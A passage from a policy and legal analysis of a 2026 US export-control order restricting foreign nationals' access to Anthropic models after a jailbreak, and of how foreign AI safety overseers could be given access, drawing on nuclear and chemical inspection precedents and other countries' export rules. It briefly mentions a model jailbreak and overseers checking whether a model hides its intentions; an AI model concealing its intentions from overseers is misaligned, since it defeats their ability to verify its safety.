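Lutnick relied on two powers, § 744.22(b) of the EAR and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1). Both have weaknesses as a basis for this order, even if using a model remotely counts as an export, which is doubtful.

Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users and uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review found this odd and noted that Lutnick had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on that basis.

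The department could answer that the section covers the risk of diversion as well as direct use. A Chinese intelligence officer could use a British account, so a ban limited to the listed countries might be easy to evade. That argument is fair when applied to millions of anonymous customers, but much less persuasive when applied to a Briton who works in Anthropic's offices and whom the company has already screened. The order did not distinguish between the two.

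The department's usual practice was also much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters about chips and chipmaking equipment for China, naming the particular buyers that worry it. The Anthropic letter named no buyer.

The second power fits a worldwide ban better, because it concerns emerging technologies essential to national security and is not confined to military intelligence. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. Using it raises a procedural difficulty. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick in a letter whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their view, § 4817(b)(2)(B) requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

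Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need formal approval from other departments. This may be right about letters under the EAR, but it does not settle whether the statute required more when the department named an emerging technology for the first time.

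The department therefore had one power that let it act quickly but applied only to certain countries. Its other power could extend worldwide but may have required a process the department did not follow. A court might accept that the two together were enough, but an oversight authority that lost access under a similar letter would still have a serious argument to make to its host government.

### Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit

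The four members of Congress asked Lutnick twelve questions, including what technical evaluations the department had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, and when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic. They also asked which criteria would lead the department to restore access and who would decide. Lutnick had not told Anthropic in his first letter what it had to do to get the requirement removed, so an authority would have had no way to estimate how long its staff would be idle.

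At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the jailbreak with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report and said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. Kessler said such assessments are made by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate, though Anthropic did not say when they reached that view.

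Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology firm with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and stop its enforcement, according to Mayer Brown. The order had forced the models' worldwide shutdown (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the department had exceeded its powers under ECRA (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*). It also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from some government restrictions.

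The suit does not appear to have produced a ruling on whether the order was lawful. The department lifted the controls seven days after Legion filed, which gave the firm most of what it wanted from the court. Courts can still decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and too short-lived to litigate, and Legion could point to Lutnick's statement that the department might adjust the requirements again. ECRA makes such cases harder to bring, because 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts most decisions under the act from the usual court review of agency action. A challenger has to show that the department exceeded the limits set by the statute or the Constitution.

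The timing is more discouraging for an overseer than the legal obstacles. The episode ended before a court could reasonably have heard full arguments, and a model can go from release to wide use in that time.

### What happened to safety work

The order shut Anthropic's foreign researchers out of Mythos 5 for 14 days and out of Fable 5 for 18. The 26 June exemption covered only Mythos 5, the underlying model, so foreign staff could return to it while the licence requirement still applied to Fable 5, the version whose safeguards needed repair.

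There is no good evidence on whether the order kept out researchers needed for the repair, as Rozenshtein had feared. Anthropic had its new classifier ready by 30 June, so the order didn't prevent a repair. But the company has not said how many of the people who would normally have done the work were foreign nationals, or whether their absence slowed it. A foreign engineer could perhaps have worked on the classifier, which is separate from Fable 5, but would have needed a licence to test it properly, because that meant sending requests to Fable 5.

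Anthropic was also unusually well staffed for the task. In the month before the launch, it had moved people from other teams and doubled the number working on safeguards. A large company can give urgent work to its American employees for two or three weeks, but a safety authority with ten technical staff would find this much harder, especially if its only specialist in the relevant method is a foreign person.

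The order also affected outside testers from other countries. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, alongside the US government and private testers. From 12 June it needed a licence because it was part of a foreign government, and there is no public sign that it received one. The exemption two weeks later went to US organisations. CAISI, by contrast, was able to test the repaired safeguards before Fable 5 returned.

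The European Union lost its access even sooner. Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House argues that excluding allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. It gives no example of a danger that a foreign institute would have caught in those 18 days, and the period was probably too short to produce one. Its argument is stronger for a control that lasts long enough to cover the testing of a new model.

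### The ten overseers under the June letters

Suppose a US lab receives the letter of 12 June with the safety authority already working in its offices. The lab has the immigration status of the authority's ten staff on file, so it does not need to shut everyone out as Anthropic did. It can close the six foreign nationals' accounts in a few minutes. The Briton, the Japanese, the Brazilian, the Chinese engineer, the French-Iranian and the Canadian secondee all lose access, because the letter covered foreign nationals from allied and rival countries alike.

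The June letter restricts foreign nationals more than the deemed-export rule normally would, because they need a licence even to ask the model questions.

The three Americans and the Indian permanent resident may continue, but only if the lab is careful about how it gives them access. Because the authority is a foreign person, a shared account in its name could be a violation even when an American is using it. The lab would do better to give each of the four a personal account on the lab's machines. If the authority had relied on ordinary customer accounts, all ten would have lost access in Anthropic's worldwide shutdown. All ten would also have needed a licence if they had worked in The Hague, because Lutnick's wording covered "any destination worldwide" and the Commerce Department treated access from abroad as an export.

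There were 12 weekdays between the letter and the return of Fable 5 on 1 July. The authority would have lost 72 of its 120 staff working days, or 60 percent. Licences would not have arrived in time. Even the Briton's, estimated earlier to take 34 days, would have come on 16 July, more than two weeks after the department lifted the requirement.

The second letter would have mattered more. It exempted listed organisations together with "their foreign national employees", and the quoted passage does not distinguish between nationalities. If the authority had been on the list, its Chinese engineer and its Briton could have regained access to Mythos 5 on the same day. The exemption might not have covered the Canadian, because the Canadian government still employs that official. No listed organisation regained access to Fable 5 until the requirement ended.

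From 26 to 30 June, the lab's own foreign engineers could use Mythos 5, but the foreign staff of an authority responsible for checking their work could not have used it if the authority was not on the list.

### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. This was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model but gave similar US organisations access. British officials reportedly saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies.

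Nobody has confirmed why Anthropic did this, and the company had not answered ITPro's request for comment when the article appeared. Attributing the decision to export law would be a mistake, because the June requirement had ended two months earlier and there is no public evidence of a new one. At about the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so a general US ban on showing unreleased models to the British government seems unlikely.

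The exclusion was also temporary. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model. Over six months, the institute tested one Anthropic model before release, missed the next and tested another. Its access changed much more than the published export rules did. A foreign tester that depends on a lab's cooperation can lose access to a model without ever learning why.

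### The voluntary framework and foreign overseers

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing frontier models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The executive order expressly did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

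The system has looked less voluntary since June. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. It released the model more widely after the administration gave its approval in July. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House that developers who stay outside the framework now understand that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

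The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It objects mainly to the secrecy. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and did not publish it.

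The missing text matters to foreign overseers. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) says it is unknown whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two assessments are not independent.) In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still withholding the text.

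Even if the framework contains no such ban, it could delay a foreign authority's access to a model. A lab that has just given an unreleased model to US officials may want their agreement before it shows the model to anyone else. An informal objection would be harder to deal with than a refused licence, because the 90-day limit on licence decisions would not apply and there would be no written decision to challenge. Anthropic's promises of 30 June are further evidence that foreign authorities could have to wait. It promised designated US government partners earlier access to its most capable models and help from its technical staff, but made no equivalent promise to foreign testers.

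The framework could also help an authority, because officials and labs could choose an international body as a trusted partner. Leaders at the G7 summit in June discussed a trusted-partner scheme for certain countries. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. The ten-person authority would be a difficult candidate, because a government that objected to a South Korean company's links with China would probably object to a Chinese engineer on the authority's staff.

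No published US rule now requires a licence for a foreign overseer just to use a frontier model. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips added no such requirement, but it left the is-informed power in place, so the department could at any time send another lab a letter like the one Anthropic received. The Center for American Progress describes two bills before Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. It wants any law that lets a president restrict a model to require disclosure and allow court review. Disclosure would be especially useful to an authority, which might otherwise never learn why its staff had lost access.

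## Exemptions written for international inspectors and joint programmes

The EAR already let international chemical-weapons inspectors see controlled technology in the United States without a licence. Staff at an American plant may show visiting inspectors controlled equipment and explain how it works, almost regardless of the inspectors' nationality. People who inspect AI models have no such exemption. A government that wanted to write one could borrow from Licence Exception GOV, which contains the rule for chemical inspectors, and from the terms on which states have let nuclear inspectors into their most secret plants. Those terms gave the inspectors access but usually kept them from getting some of the evidence they wanted.

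### The five paragraphs of Licence Exception GOV

GOV is § 740.11 of the EAR. The table follows the June 2026 text in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. "600 series" items are military items that the EAR cover, and the Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists are supplements that name items needing extra care. Country Group E:1 contains states that the US government accuses of supporting terrorism, including Iran, and E:2 contains states under a unilateral US embargo.

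| Paragraph | Who benefits | What it covers | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, its European counterpart | Commodities and software for nuclear inspections | Very Sensitive and encryption items; Sensitive and 600 series items outside Country Group A:5 |
| (b) | US agencies, and their cooperative programmes with foreign governments or international organisations | Items the work requires | In cooperative programmes, items controlled for chemical or biological weapons reasons; most items for military, police or intelligence bodies of E:1 and E:2 governments |
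| (c) | "Cooperating governments", NATO and some intergovernmental bodies | Items for official use | Very Sensitive, encryption, cybersecurity and nuclear-proliferation items; some optical-sensor technology; items barred from a separate exception called STA; Sensitive and 600 series items, except for A:5 governments and NATO |
| (d) | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Inspection equipment, training, and technology revealed at inspected sites | Samples collected in the United States; equipment no longer in official use; 600 series items outside A:5 |
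| (e) | Suppliers of the International Space Station | Certain space hardware needed at a launch site within 45 days | Nationals of E:1 countries; anyone under a US end-user restriction; parts for foreign manufacturers |

Paragraph (d) is the best precedent for AI oversight. It covers technology that foreign members of an inspection team learn by looking at equipment or talking to people, in the United States or abroad. It also covers their later use of that knowledge in other countries, so a chemist who has toured a plant in Texas can use what they learned there when inspecting one in India. The OPCW must keep effective control of the equipment it receives, and the exception applies only if confidential business information is strictly protected.

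The paragraph's one direct restriction on inspectors' nationality is that nationals of E:1 countries, such as Iran, need BIS permission to use computers upgraded beyond a set performance level with processors exported under License Exception GOV. A similar restriction in an AI rule could affect the authority's French-Iranian staff member, because the wording makes no exception for people who have since acquired another citizenship.

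Paragraph (a), which covers nuclear inspectors, is narrower because it doesn't mention technology. It lets the IAEA receive an export-controlled camera, but not export-controlled information about how a machine works. This may be partly because other US agencies control most nuclear know-how. An AI exception copied from paragraph (a) would let a lab send overseers a finished program, but wouldn't cover the training methods they had come to examine.

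Whether an organisation qualifies under paragraph (c) depends on its members. Cooperating governments are those in Country Group A:1, plus Singapore and Taiwan, and a civil intergovernmental body has the same status if all its members are cooperating governments. The European Space Agency qualifies, but the United Nations, the World Bank and the European Aviation Safety Agency do not, because each has at least one member that is not a cooperating government. The exclusion of cybersecurity items would also be a problem for an AI authority, since it could cover transcripts in which a model builds a working attack.

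A US government that wanted to help an authority quickly would probably use paragraph (b), which covers cooperative programmes with any international organisation on three main conditions. An agreement must be in force, the lab must have a contract with a US agency to provide the items, and the head of the responsible US department or agency, or a designated official, must authorise the transfers in writing. The authorisation must name the items and the users, and may restrict which foreigners can see technology. The US government would therefore decide the terms. The exclusion for biological items could also keep overseers from seeing a model's most dangerous answers about pathogens.

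Under the Space Station paragraph, a supplier whose launch is delayed may ask once to keep the hardware abroad for six more months. Unusually, the request counts as granted if BIS doesn't contact the supplier within 30 days. Under ordinary licensing, an overseer has no access until BIS answers.

### How nuclear inspectors got into enrichment plants

Uranium-enrichment plants are a close parallel to AI labs because inspectors might learn dangerous information there. These plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges to concentrate the isotope U-235. An operator can rearrange a plant that makes reactor fuel so that it makes bomb material, and inspectors need to check that this hasn't happened. But an inspector who learns how the centrifuges work could help another country build them.

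In PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an IAEA official recalls that the Dutch plant at Almelo refused entry when the agency first tried to inspect it, even though the inspector had come from the US Department of Energy. From outside, the IAEA could not assure anyone that uranium wasn't being diverted or enriched too far.

Walker found in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017) that disputes of this kind delayed a standard approach for more than a decade. In November 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology joined the IAEA and Euratom in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. The three that shared the Almelo technology could not agree, and by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch government would settle terms with the inspectors on its own. The owners of a joint AI lab could easily have similar disagreements.

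After two and a half years, the project chose "limited-frequency unannounced access", as Menzel reported in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge hall, typically within two hours of giving notice, and do so 4 to 14 times a year, according to Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009) in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*. Inside the hall, they compare the pipes with reference photographs, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium. They don't examine the centrifuges' rotors and bearings, which are the most secret parts.

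Operators can arrange the visit to protect those secrets. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* suggests fixed inspection routes from which inspectors can see the pipes but not proprietary equipment. Operators may use curtains or covers only where restricting access to a location would not be enough. Sensitive drawings can stay at the plant in a store that both the state and the IAEA have sealed, so neither can open it without the other noticing.

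These terms limit the evidence available to inspectors. The reference photographs also normally stay on site, so analysts at the agency's headquarters can't study them. The IAEA's criteria provide for taking uranium samples inside the hall, but Durst and colleagues reported that inspectors seldom do so. Some countries also refuse visits at night or on holidays.

The agreed approach also had a more serious gap. An operator could secretly feed extra uranium into the plant and remove the product for further enrichment elsewhere. According to figures in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010), enriching uranium to 5 percent takes 4,200 of the 5,400 units of work needed to reach 90 percent, a level suitable for a bomb. The operator would have done 78 percent of the work at a plant under inspection.

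The 1983 approach did not address this gap, which the IAEA began to close only in the years before 2010. It combined random inspections with a "mailbox", in which the operator promptly records each movement of uranium and can't retrieve the entry later. An AI lab could similarly record every large training run as it starts, and overseers could then choose some entries to check in detail.

Remote monitoring can reduce the need for visits, but it involves a similar compromise. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) describes instruments that would send the IAEA only a green, yellow, orange or red light. This would protect the operator's production data but leave inspectors with no data to confirm that the instruments had worked correctly. Foreign overseers who receive only a score from a colleague's test of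 a model are in much the same position.

The same analysis found that unannounced visits can catch the production of bomb-grade material only if making enough for a weapon takes about 20 to 30 days, which is likely only in small plants. A lab can change a model's behaviour much faster than that by training it further, so occasional visits would work even less well for AI oversight.

### Refused inspectors, managed access and chemical samples

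States can also reject individual nuclear inspectors. The IAEA's director general appoints an inspector with the board's approval. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency then proposes the inspector to each state and proceeds only if that state agrees. Under the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that many states have accepted, a state that does not reply within three months is considered to have agreed.

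A refusal affects one person, and the agency can propose someone else while the rest of the team keeps working. That is much better than an order like that of June 2026, which would have shut out six of the ten overseers at once. But a state can use the same right to remove the people who know its plants best. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said they were about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country. An AI authority with only one specialist in reading a model's internals could lose that skill through a single refusal.

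Under "managed access", the host state admits inspectors but limits what they can see or measure to protect secrets. A protocol between the UK government (2018) and the IAEA requires the agency to protect commercial and technological secrets and to do no more than its purpose requires. In the United States, a version of the NRC's rules archived in 2013 lets the regulator decide whether inspectors need access to certain additional locations, which gives the host state a say in where they look.

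Nuclear agreements offer a partial remedy. If a state decides that unusual circumstances require longer-lasting limits on access, it must promptly make arrangements that still let the IAEA do its job. The director general reports each arrangement to the agency's board, so other governments at least learn that a limit exists.

Paragraph (d) excludes samples that chemical inspectors collect in the United States, and the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 on condition that no such sample would go to a foreign laboratory. Inspectors can still have a sample analysed inside the country, but no laboratory elsewhere can repeat the test, so other governments have to trust work done in the state under inspection. US law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

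### A draft exception for an AI safety authority

An exception for overseers could combine parts of all these arrangements. In plain words, it might read as follows:

1. **Items.** The lab may show the authority the technology, source code and weights of any model under review, and may let its staff use the model. This applies whether the item is on the control list or BIS has controlled it by letter.
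2. **Purpose.** The authority may use this access only to assess the safety of the lab's models and report its findings to its member governments.
3. **Persons.** The exception covers the authority itself and all the technical staff, including secondees, whom it names to BIS. BIS has 30 days to object to a person in writing and give a reason. If it doesn't, the person may start. The authority may replace anyone refused, and its governing board reviews repeated refusals.
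4. **Safeguards.** Staff examine controlled material on the lab's premises, using machines the lab controls. A compliance officer who is independent of the lab's research managers keeps the access records. The lab reports any further limit on access to the governing board.
5. **Exclusions.** Nobody may remove weights, or recordings detailed enough to reconstruct them. The exception doesn't cover data under the State Department's arms rules or anyone under a US end-user restriction. Staff may not pass on the lab's methods for building a model.

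The second sentence of the items clause would need a matching change elsewhere in the EAR. End-use controls such as § 744.22 generally override licence exceptions unless they provide otherwise. If BIS added the exception without amending that section, its next letter to a lab could still bar all six foreign overseers as soon as it arrived.

BIS would probably object most to the persons clause. It has overlooked the nationality of a trusted organisation's staff before, in the employee exemption under 4E091 and again on 26 June 2026. But treating its silence as consent is a much larger concession for a frontier model than for space hardware waiting at a launch site. BIS might accept a version that requires its express approval for people whose latest citizenship or permanent residence is in a D:5 country and treats silence as consent for everyone else.

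The exclusions would also limit the authority's work. Paragraph (d) lets chemical inspectors apply abroad what they learned in the United States, but an overseer under this draft could not explain an American lab's training method to colleagues inspecting a lab in Britain. The ban on removing recordings would stop a member government from repeating a test in its own laboratory. The authority could reduce this second problem by keeping the recordings at the lab under joint seal, as nuclear inspectors do with drawings, so that another approved team could check them later.

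### Testing the draft on the ten overseers

Suppose the authority's members are the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Canada. It still employs the same ten people, so the Brazilian and the Chinese engineer work for an organisation their governments have not joined. The table compares the current paragraph (c) with the draft, assuming that BIS controls the model and none of the exclusions applies.

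| Staff member | Paragraph (c), close partners only | Paragraph (c), with China as a member | Draft exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three US citizens and the Indian permanent resident | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Briton, Japanese, Canadian secondee | Arguably covered | Not covered | Covered after 30 days |
| French-Iranian | Arguably covered, as French | Not covered | Covered unless BIS objects |
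| Brazilian | Unclear | Not covered | Covered after 30 days |
| Chinese citizen | Unclear | Not covered | BIS would probably object |

The entries for paragraph (c) are tentative because that paragraph was written for governments receiving items for official use in their own or each other's territory. It doesn't mention the nationality of an organisation's staff or releases at a private lab.

The draft would work fairly well if only close partners were members. If the United States objected to the Chinese engineer and the French-Iranian, eight of the ten could still examine the model. Suppose, as before, that BIS imposes a control 60 days before a model's release. If the authority had named its staff when it hired them, those cleared could keep working without a break. Even if it named them only on the day of the control, they could start on day 30, whereas by the earlier estimate an ordinary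 licence for the Brazilian would arrive two days after the release.

If China joins, paragraph (c) no longer applies to anyone, so the Briton, the Japanese and the Canadian lose whatever cover it gave them, although nothing about them or their governments has changed. A cooperative programme under paragraph (b) would still be legally possible, but a senior US official or designee would have to sign a document naming who could see the model.

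The draft would formally give the same result, but a refusal would matter more politically. China could nominate a replacement, whom BIS would probably refuse too, and the governing board would then have to settle a dispute between its two most powerful members.

A compromise would let the Chinese engineer help choose the tests and see the scores, while colleagues from other countries examined the weights and the raw recordings. China might accept this if it trusted some of those colleagues, but it would be relying on people the United States had approved. The US government might refuse even this. Such an exception is therefore realistic for an authority made up of US partners but doubtful for one that includes China.

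### Where the comparison with inspectors breaks down

Overseers spend far more time on site than inspectors usually do. If a team of two enters a centrifuge hall 14 times a year, that makes 28 person-days. Ten overseers who each work 220 days a year spend 2,200 person-days in the lab. A plant can cover its secret equipment for an afternoon visit, but a lab can't hide its methods from people who work there all year.

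Long stays have a precedent in nuclear inspection, which the IAEA says can be continuous at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The length of the stay is therefore not a decisive objection to the draft, though it strengthens the case for vetting individuals.

More importantly, nuclear inspectors can often do their job without learning a plant's secrets. They want to know how much uranium the plant holds and how enriched it is, and they can establish much of this from pipes, cylinders and traces on surfaces. An overseer checking whether a model is hiding its intentions may have to study the internal workings that the lab and the host state most want to protect, so concealing those workings could make the check impossible.

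Model weights are also far easier to steal than a centrifuge. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the code and enough computing power could run the copy immediately, whereas an inspector who memorised part of a centrifuge's design would still need a factory to use it.

Nuclear accounting would not reveal the theft either. Careful measurement may show that uranium is missing from a plant, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged. A lab would have to prevent the copying, for instance by limiting how much data can leave the room where overseers work. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, taking out the whole model would require 1,000 days, yet the overseers could still send out their charts, scores and written findings.

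## Choosing a host state, and how far US rules follow the model abroad

A safety authority in Britain could show all ten of its technical staff a British lab's controlled technology without an export licence, because British controls depend on where people are, not on their nationality. In Australia, two of the ten would need permits. The number could be all ten in Japan and at least nine in China. These differences matter most for a model trained by one of the host country's own labs. A model from the United States remains subject to US law abroad, so the authority has to satisfy two sets of rules.

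The official guides to technology transfer in Britain, Japan and Australia do not name AI weights as a controlled item, and neither does China's export control statute. Each government keeps a separate control list that it can amend, as does the European Union, so an authority would have to check the current lists before choosing a host. The three guides count "models" as technical information, but they list them alongside blueprints and formulae, and such information is controlled mainly when someone needs it to develop, produce or use a listed product. A general-purpose AI model is therefore probably uncontrolled in those countries until the government lists it or worries about a particular use. Comparing hosts becomes important once a host has listed its lab's model.

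### Britain and the European Union

The UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research* states that Britain has no deemed exports, so the recipient's nationality does not affect whether export controls apply. A lab in London can show a listed technology to a Chinese engineer in the same building without making an export. The main exception, set out in the UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, is technology for weapons of mass destruction outside the UK, which needs a licence even when it is shared within the UK. The Export Control Order 2008 exempts published information and basic scientific research.

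The rules become strict when someone leaves the country. If the Chinese engineer opens the lab's controlled files from Beijing, the lab has exported them to China, and if the Briton opens them from Lisbon, the lab has exported them to Portugal. An employee who carries the files abroad on a laptop needs a licence, even with no plan to show them to anyone.

An authority in London might therefore find it easier to examine a model than to report on it. Reading a controlled document aloud on a call to Ottawa counts as a transfer, and so does describing it in enough detail to have the same effect. Britain requires a licence for a transfer even if the sender encrypts the material, so Forethought's plan to give each founding government part of the encrypted weights could need British licences if the lab were in Britain. US law, by contrast, exempts much encrypted storage abroad.

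Britain checks nationality separately through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires some foreigners to get a certificate before they study certain sensitive subjects. The UK government describes this as a condition of study, so the scheme might never apply to the authority's engineers.

The EU's Regulation 2021/821 also applies mainly when technology leaves the EU as a whole. Northern Ireland still follows the EU's dual-use rules, so according to the UK government, a lab in Belfast can send most dual-use technology to anyone in the EU without a licence, whatever the recipient's nationality. The exceptions are a short list of the most sensitive items, and technology for weapons of mass destruction outside the EU.

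One part of the regulation restricts what people may tell foreigners inside the EU. Someone based in a member state may need an authorisation to give technical assistance, such as training, to a resident of a non-EU country who is visiting temporarily. This applies only if the assistance relates to a listed item that may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A Dutch lab could explain its model to the Canadian secondee without needing this authorisation. But member states can add national controls on public-security grounds, so an authority in The Hague would also have to check Dutch law.

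### Japan's test of foreign influence

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) requires a licence when a "resident" gives controlled technology to a "non-resident", even if both are in Tokyo. A foreigner normally becomes a resident by working at an office in Japan or staying there for six months. A Chinese engineer who joins a Tokyo company is therefore usually a resident from the start.

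International bodies are an exception. METI's guide for universities and research institutes classes them and their foreign staff as non-residents. When an employee receives technology for their employer's work, the ministry looks at the employer's status instead of the employee's. On that reading, a Japanese lab would need a licence to show a listed model to any of the authority's ten staff, even the Japanese citizen.

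The authority could avoid this by incorporating as a Japanese company. Its staff would then generally be residents, and a newer test would decide who needed a licence. Since 1 May 2022, METI has treated a resident as a non-resident if they are under strong foreign influence, which it defines in three ways:

- The person works under contract for a foreign government or company and must follow its orders.
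- The person receives at least a quarter of their income from a foreign government.
- The person acts in Japan on a foreign government's instructions or at its request.

The test also applies to Japanese citizens. METI's *Request for Your Cooperation for Compliance with the Regulations of Deemed Export* (2021), a handout for new university staff, gives the examples of a professor who also works for a foreign university and a student on a foreign government scholarship. It adds that such people are not necessarily a security concern.

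The results can be the opposite of those under US law. The Chinese engineer would not need a licence unless Beijing paid or instructed them. Under the guide, a legal duty to help a foreign state's intelligence services does not trigger the licence requirement, but an actual request does. The Canadian secondee would probably need a licence because Ottawa pays their salary, even if an agreement gave the authority's orders priority over Ottawa's.

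This test measures influence more directly than nationality does, but it suits an oversight body badly. If a member government asked one of its nationals on the staff to look into a problem at the lab, that request could itself make a licence necessary. The test is also easy to evade, because employers can largely meet their duty by asking staff to declare any foreign ties, and someone working secretly for a government would lie.

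### Australia's list of trusted countries

The Parliament of Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* created an Australian version of the deemed-export rule. Since 1 September 2024, section 10A of the amended law has required a permit to supply controlled technology to a foreign person inside Australia. Criminal penalties, including up to ten years in prison, took effect in March 2025. The Australian Department of Defence's *Rules for supplying DSGL technology within Australia* (2024) gives the example of a PhD supervisor who hands controlled blueprints for a hypersonic vehicle to a student from a country not on Australia's trusted list.

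The offence is broader than the US rule in two ways. "Technology" includes listed software, with no exclusion for object code, and giving someone access to technology counts as supplying it. An Australian lab might therefore need a permit to give the Brazilian access to a folder of controlled files, even if the Brazilian never opened them.

But the law exempts most of the people an authority would employ. A citizen or permanent resident of a country on the Foreign Country List needs no permit. According to *Export Control Changes* (2024), a guide from the Australian regulator, Defence Export Controls, the list includes the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and India, but not Brazil, China or Iran. The French-Iranian is exempt as a French citizen, because only one of a person's nationalities has to be on the list. The Canadian is exempt from the first day, because the exemption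 has no employment test.

The lab would need separate permits for the remaining two engineers, the Brazilian and the Chinese, because Defence Export Controls does not issue bulk permits for these releases. It would not need a permit for an engineer who held a sufficiently high security clearance from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand or the United States.

Australian law also has an exception close to what an AI safety authority would want. Under section 5C(1B), a supply generally needs no permit if it follows an agreement or arrangement between Australia and one or more foreign countries. A treaty that created the authority and provided for access to the lab's models could therefore cover all ten staff. It could also cover the authority itself, which, as a treaty body, would not belong to any country on the list. However, the responsible minister can exclude particular items from this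 exemption and from the one for trusted countries.

### China's rule on Chinese citizens abroad

The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) applies when any Chinese citizen or organisation provides controlled items, including technical data, to a foreign organisation or foreigner. A Chinese lab would therefore need a licence to show a listed model to nine of the ten staff, and perhaps to the Chinese engineer too, if the authority counted as a foreign organisation. The law firm Pillsbury (2020) warned that the rule could affect exchanges between Chinese and foreign colleagues within one company. China's dual-use regulation, as translated by CSET, also covers transfers through "cooperation" and "assistance", which describes much of what a lab does for its inspectors.

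The government can control a model that isn't on the list. Article 9 lets it impose temporary controls on unlisted technology for up to two years and then extend them. Article 12 requires a licence for any other item if the exporter knows, should know or has been told by the government that it may endanger national security. Article 10 also lets the government ban exports of controlled items to a named organisation or individual, so it could name the authority or one of its staff.

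The law could affect the authority even in London. The Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *Understanding China's Export Control Law* advises that the law applies to transfers by Chinese citizens to foreigners anywhere in the world. If the Chinese engineer explained a listed technique to the Briton at the next desk, the engineer might need permission from Beijing. Pillsbury wrote only that the law "may" cover such transfers. Beijing would struggle to police conversations in a London office, but an engineer with family in China might still avoid them.

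### US-origin models abroad

Under § 734.3 of the EAR, US-origin items remain subject to the regulations wherever they are. If a Californian lab sends a controlled model's weights to a joint lab in London, the London lab may need two licences to send a copy on to Brazil, a British one because the weights are leaving Britain and a US one because they are of US origin. Showing the weights to a Brazilian in London needs no British licence, but it is a deemed reexport under US law unless § 734.20 exempts it. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in the regulations that complying with one country's law does not excuse anyone from the other's.

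### Weights trained abroad on US-controlled chips

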